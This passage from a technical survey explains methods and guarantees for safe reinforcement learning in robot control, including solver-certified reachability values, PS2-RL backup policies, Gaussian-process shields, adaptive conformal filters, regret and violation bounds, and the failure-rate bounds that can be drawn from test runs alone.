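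Taking more samples helps bound the worst residual only if there is a limit on how much the residual can change between them. If it can change by at most L per unit of distance, and every state is within h of a sample, then the worst residual is at most the largest measured one plus L × h. But covering a ten-dimensional space with just ten samples along each dimension takes ten billion samples, because the number grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for grids.

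Without a model, the agent also can't compute the exact backup in a random environment. It observes one next state at a time, so each difference it measures reflects both the network's error and the randomness of the transition.

### Checking every point with a solver

For a small system, a computer can check the residual at every point of a region, rather than only at sampled points. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) does this for the travel-cost value. In its version, the controller tries to reach a target set, and the value is negative at exactly the states from which it can.

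In continuous time, the exact value W satisfies an equation of the form

λW = h + lowest achievable rate of change of W

where h is the travel cost and λ is the discount rate. Adding a constant ε to W raises the left side by λε. The right side stays the same, because a constant has no slope. A uniform error of ε in the value therefore appears as a constant offset of λε in the equation. Solanki and colleagues use this to turn a limit on the equation's residual into a limit on the value's error. If the residual is at most r everywhere, the error is at most r/λ, provided the starting condition is at least that accurate. This is the continuous-time version of ρ/(1 − γ).

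The demonstration used a double integrator with accelerations between −1 and 1. The target was the strip within 0.5 of the origin. The certification then went as follows:

1. Train a small network, with two layers of 40 units, to satisfy the equation.
2. Write the whole network out as one formula and differentiate it exactly.
3. Ask a solver called dReal whether any point with position and velocity between −2.5 and 2.5 has a residual above 0.1.
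4. If the solver finds such a point, add it to the training data and try again. If it proves that there is none, accept the network.

The solver found no such point, to a numerical precision of 10⁻⁸. With a discount rate of 1 per second, this is meant to show that the learned value is within 0.1 of the exact value throughout the box. If it is, the controller can certainly reach the target from any state with a learned value below −0.1. The certified set of states from which it might reach the target contains every state with a learned value of 0.1 or less.

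That second set is the whole box. The travel cost is never positive, so the exact value is never above zero, and an estimate within 0.1 of it can never be above 0.1. A better network with a smaller tolerance would have the same problem. If the set is a failure set instead of a target, the certificate could prove that failure is unavoidable from some states, but it could never prove that a state is safe. The flat region of zeros also causes poor accuracy, but this problem is more serious. A value with a real margin on the safe side would avoid it.

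The edge of the box is another weak point. A state at position 2.5 with outward velocity leaves the box whatever the controller does, so its value depends on states the solver never checked. The discrete-time version of the argument assumes that no trajectory leaves the region. The demonstration used the continuous-time version, which omits this assumption, but a small residual inside the box still doesn't limit errors that come in from outside. In a comparison with a numerical solution, however, the differences were only about 0.01.

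The solver also requires the equations of motion, and the search becomes harder with every added dimension. Solanki and colleagues leave larger systems to future work and note that retraining on the solver's counterexamples is not guaranteed to ever produce a network that passes the solver's check.

### Learning a policy and checking where it leads

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid certifying a learned value at all. Their method, PS2-RL, learns a backup policy and then checks, during operation, what that policy would do from the robot's current state. It has four parts:

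- The *base set* is a small region around a resting point, such as a quadrotor hovering well below a ceiling. A simple linear controller provably keeps the robot in it.
- The learned *safe-arrival policy* brings the robot into the base set as quickly as possible without a failure on the way. Its training value has the same form as the recoverability value that Guan and Li used for driving.
- A simulation of the backup policy from the current state checks that the robot would stay safe and be in the base set after a fixed time T.
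- A final layer replaces the task policy's action with the closest one that keeps this backup plan available.

The proof covers the base set and the final layer, and it holds however good or bad the learned policy is. A poor safe-arrival policy brings the robot back from fewer states, which restricts the task policy more but doesn't make it unsafe. The task policy can also be arbitrary, since the final layer corrects its actions.

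The proof needs exact, deterministic equations of motion in which the control inputs enter linearly, and the robot must start in a state from which the backup plan works. The checks happen at separate moments, both along the simulated plan and during operation, so the guarantee covers the time in between only if the dynamics are smooth and the control rate is fast enough. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based constraints and hardware tests to future work.

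In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle was given a path to track that swung 2.5 m to either side, but it had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state dimensions was given a vertical loop to track whose top was half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. PS2-RL had no safety violations in 10,000 test runs on either task. Its typical position error on the loop was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m when a hand-designed backup policy replaced the learned one.

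Learning helped by enlarging the set of states from which the robot could return. In the quadrotor test, the hand-designed policy could return from 60% of the relevant states, and the learned policy from 84%. Near the ceiling, the share rose from 35.5% to 69.3%.

Yun and colleagues also compared the set with a grid solution in a separate test of the vehicle. They trained a new policy with three seconds to return, up from one second in the main experiment. At 5 m/s, the set contained 98.18% of the grid points that the numerical solution classified as safe. This shows that the method can find nearly all of the safe set, but the test covered only one speed in a three-dimensional system. There was no grid solution for the quadrotor.

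The final layer has to stay active after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from their best quadrotor policy, all 1,000 test runs broke the ceiling limit, by half a metre on average. When they added the layer to a policy that had trained without it, every run was safe, but training through the layer cut the tracking errors by a further 41% to 45%. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, which was fast enough for the layer to run continuously.

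### When the equations are unknown

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a similar backup plan for a system whose equations the agent has to learn. The agent models them with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an average outcome and its uncertainty, which is large where data are scarce. Before each action, the shield uses this model to predict where the system would go if it took that action and then followed a linear backup controller. The prediction for each future step is a region that contains the state with high probability. The shield allows the action only if all these regions lie in the safe area and the last one lies in an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup controller.

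The guarantee is probabilistic because each decision may have a small chance of error, and these chances add up over a run. In a test with a simulated one-legged hopper, the allowed chance of error was 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 0.1 over a 1,000-step run, so the proved probability of a safe run was at least 90%. Proving 99.9% would require lowering the allowed chance to one in a million per step. Across ten tasks, the proved bounds ranged from 90% to 99%, while the shielded agents were safe in every test at the end of training.

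The bound holds only if the Gaussian process is *calibrated*, meaning that its errors stay within its predicted uncertainty, and this too is true only with some probability. The calculation also treats every predicted distribution as a bell curve. Someone must also supply the backup controller and its invariant set, which takes considerable knowledge of a system that the method treats as unknown.

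The hopper shows why that last requirement matters. Its invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stood still, stayed safe and earned the full reward for remaining upright.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, start with a learned safety value that may be wrong and adjust the filter's threshold during operation. Their method, ACoFi, is for filters that work from camera images:

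1. Before an action, note the value Q that the network predicts for it.
2. After the action, compute the usual safety target from the new image, and record by how much the prediction was too high. A prediction of 3 followed by a target of 2.4 gives an error of 0.6.
3. Add a safety allowance to the switching threshold, large enough to cover most of the errors so far.
4. If an error exceeds the allowance, cover a larger share of past errors from then on. If not, cover a slightly smaller share.

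This method, *adaptive conformal inference*, ensures that, in the long run, errors exceed the allowance in at most a chosen share α of steps, however conditions change. The share can be higher at first. One of the tests uses a learning rate of 0.05 and, usually, α = 0.2. With these settings and a starting value of 0.2, the proved limit after T steps is 0.2 + 17/T, which is 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

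A guarantee on the long-run average is much weaker than one of safety at every step, and one bad step in five would be enough to cause a crash. ACoFi also measures error as the difference between two outputs of the same network, so it records no error if the network rates an obstacle as harmless both before and after the car approaches. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and note that it doesn't certify the backup policy.

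In a simulated driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, a filter with a fixed threshold spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states with a negative learned value, compared with 36 for ACoFi at α = 0.2 and 20 at α = 0.1. Since these figures also come from the learned value, they don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

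### Regret and violations against an adversary

Another kind of theorem bounds the total harm an agent does while it learns. *Regret* is the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average regret per episode approaches zero. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* proved such a bound on regret in 2021 for an agent facing an adversary, without safety constraints. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, add a constraint and a bound on its violations.

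In their setting, the next state depends on the agent's action, the adversary's action and random noise. The agent must keep its expected total *utility*, a score for safe behaviour, at or above a level b whatever the adversary does. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, repeats three steps:

1. From all the data so far, work out which equations of motion are still plausible.
2. Choose the agent's policy as if the most favourable of these were true, and the adversary's policy as if the least favourable were.
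3. Run one episode with both policies and add it to the data.

Optimism makes the agent explore policies that might turn out well. The adversary's pessimism focuses training on dangerous disturbances. As data accumulate, fewer equations remain plausible, and the optimistic and pessimistic views move closer together.

The usual multiplier on the constraint doesn't work here because it combines reward and utility into one score, which a single adversary then attacks. But the disturbance that delays a car the most may differ from the one most likely to cause an accident. RHC-UCRL instead subtracts a large penalty only when utility falls below the threshold b, so utility above b doesn't raise the score.

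The violation measure also keeps a surplus in one episode from cancelling a shortfall in another. If the utility is 2 below the required level in one episode and 2 above it in the next, a plain sum gives a violation of 0, while this measure gives 2.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If total violation equaled the square root of the number of episodes, for instance, it would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000. The average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but violations would still occur.

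The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and policies, a reset to the same starting state after every episode, known reward and utility functions, and a calibrated model. It also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policies in the second step, which Ganguly and colleagues say is hard to do directly. The regret bound includes a factor Cᴴ, where H is the length of an episode and C is greater than 1. If C were 2, this factor would be about a million for 20 steps and 10³⁰ for 100 steps, so for long episodes the bound is of little use for any realistic amount of training.

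The constraint is also on an expected sum, so it allows the same occasional disasters as an ordinary cost budget.

### Safety during training and afterwards

A guarantee for the finished policy doesn't protect the robot while it is learning. Many of the methods in earlier sections let a simulated robot fail thousands of times, which is harmless, but an agent that learns in the real world must be protected starting with its first action. Ganai and colleagues list safety during training as an open problem, especially for an agent that gets only one attempt and no resets.

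The methods described above differ in which period they cover.

| Method | Kind of promise | While learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL (Yun and colleagues) | Certain, if the equations are exact | Covers training of the task policy; the backup policy must learn first, in simulation | Covered while the final layer stays active |
| Gaussian-process shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Probabilistic | Covered only once the model is calibrated; violations occurred early on | Covered with the proved probability |
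| ACoFi (Huriot and colleagues) | Long-run average | Not covered | Covers the share of large prediction errors |
| RHC-UCRL (Ganguly and colleagues) | Long-run average, with high probability | Total violation grows slowly but is not zero | No separate limit for a single final policy |

An agent that must be safe from the start needs some safe behaviour before it begins learning. In SOOPER, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), this is a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. The agent explores optimistically but falls back on the cautious policy when its pessimistic prediction indicates danger. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy, and they report tests on real hardware.

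Without such a starting point or other prior knowledge, the agent could learn that an action is fatal only by trying it. This is also why the strongest results concern simple settings. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, guarantee that no episode violates the constraint during learning, but only when the sets of states and actions are finite and the constraint limits expected cost. Schiffer and Janson (2026), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove a regret bound for safe learning in a one-dimensional linear system. They attribute the difficulty to the way safety, exploration and performance interact. For example, a robot that avoids risky states learns less about which of them are really dangerous.

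### What tests alone can establish

For most of the systems in this field, the main evidence is a series of test runs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for n = 1,500 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1500) ≈ 0.002

Observing no failures in 1,500 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate per run. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of one failure in a million runs would require about three million runs without a failure. With a single failure in the 1,500 runs, the bound rises to about 0.32%.

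Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on how often the system runs. A thousand delivery robots each making ten trips a day could have up to 20 failures a day without contradicting the test result.

The runs also have to be independent, so 1,500 episodes of 1,000 steps don't count as 1.5 million tests. The 10,000 safe runs of PS2-RL on each task came from ten separately trained policies with 1,000 runs each. For any one of these policies, testing alone gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If a team tests 20 policies and deploys the one with the best record, that record is partly luck, so the team needs fresh runs to estimate the policy's failure rate.

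The bound applies only to the conditions used in the test runs. The gameplay filter, for example, usually withstood random forces but almost always failed against an adversary trained to defeat it. More runs with random forces would not have revealed this. A trained adversary makes the test harder, but passing a test against a weak one can also give false confidence.

Hardware tests cover parts of the system that proofs usually leave out, such as sensor delays, loose joints and programming errors. Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL with an older shield that also simulates a recovery before it accepts an action. On the vehicle task, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2% of runs with the older shield, apparently because the shield switched abruptly back and forth between two policies near the edge.
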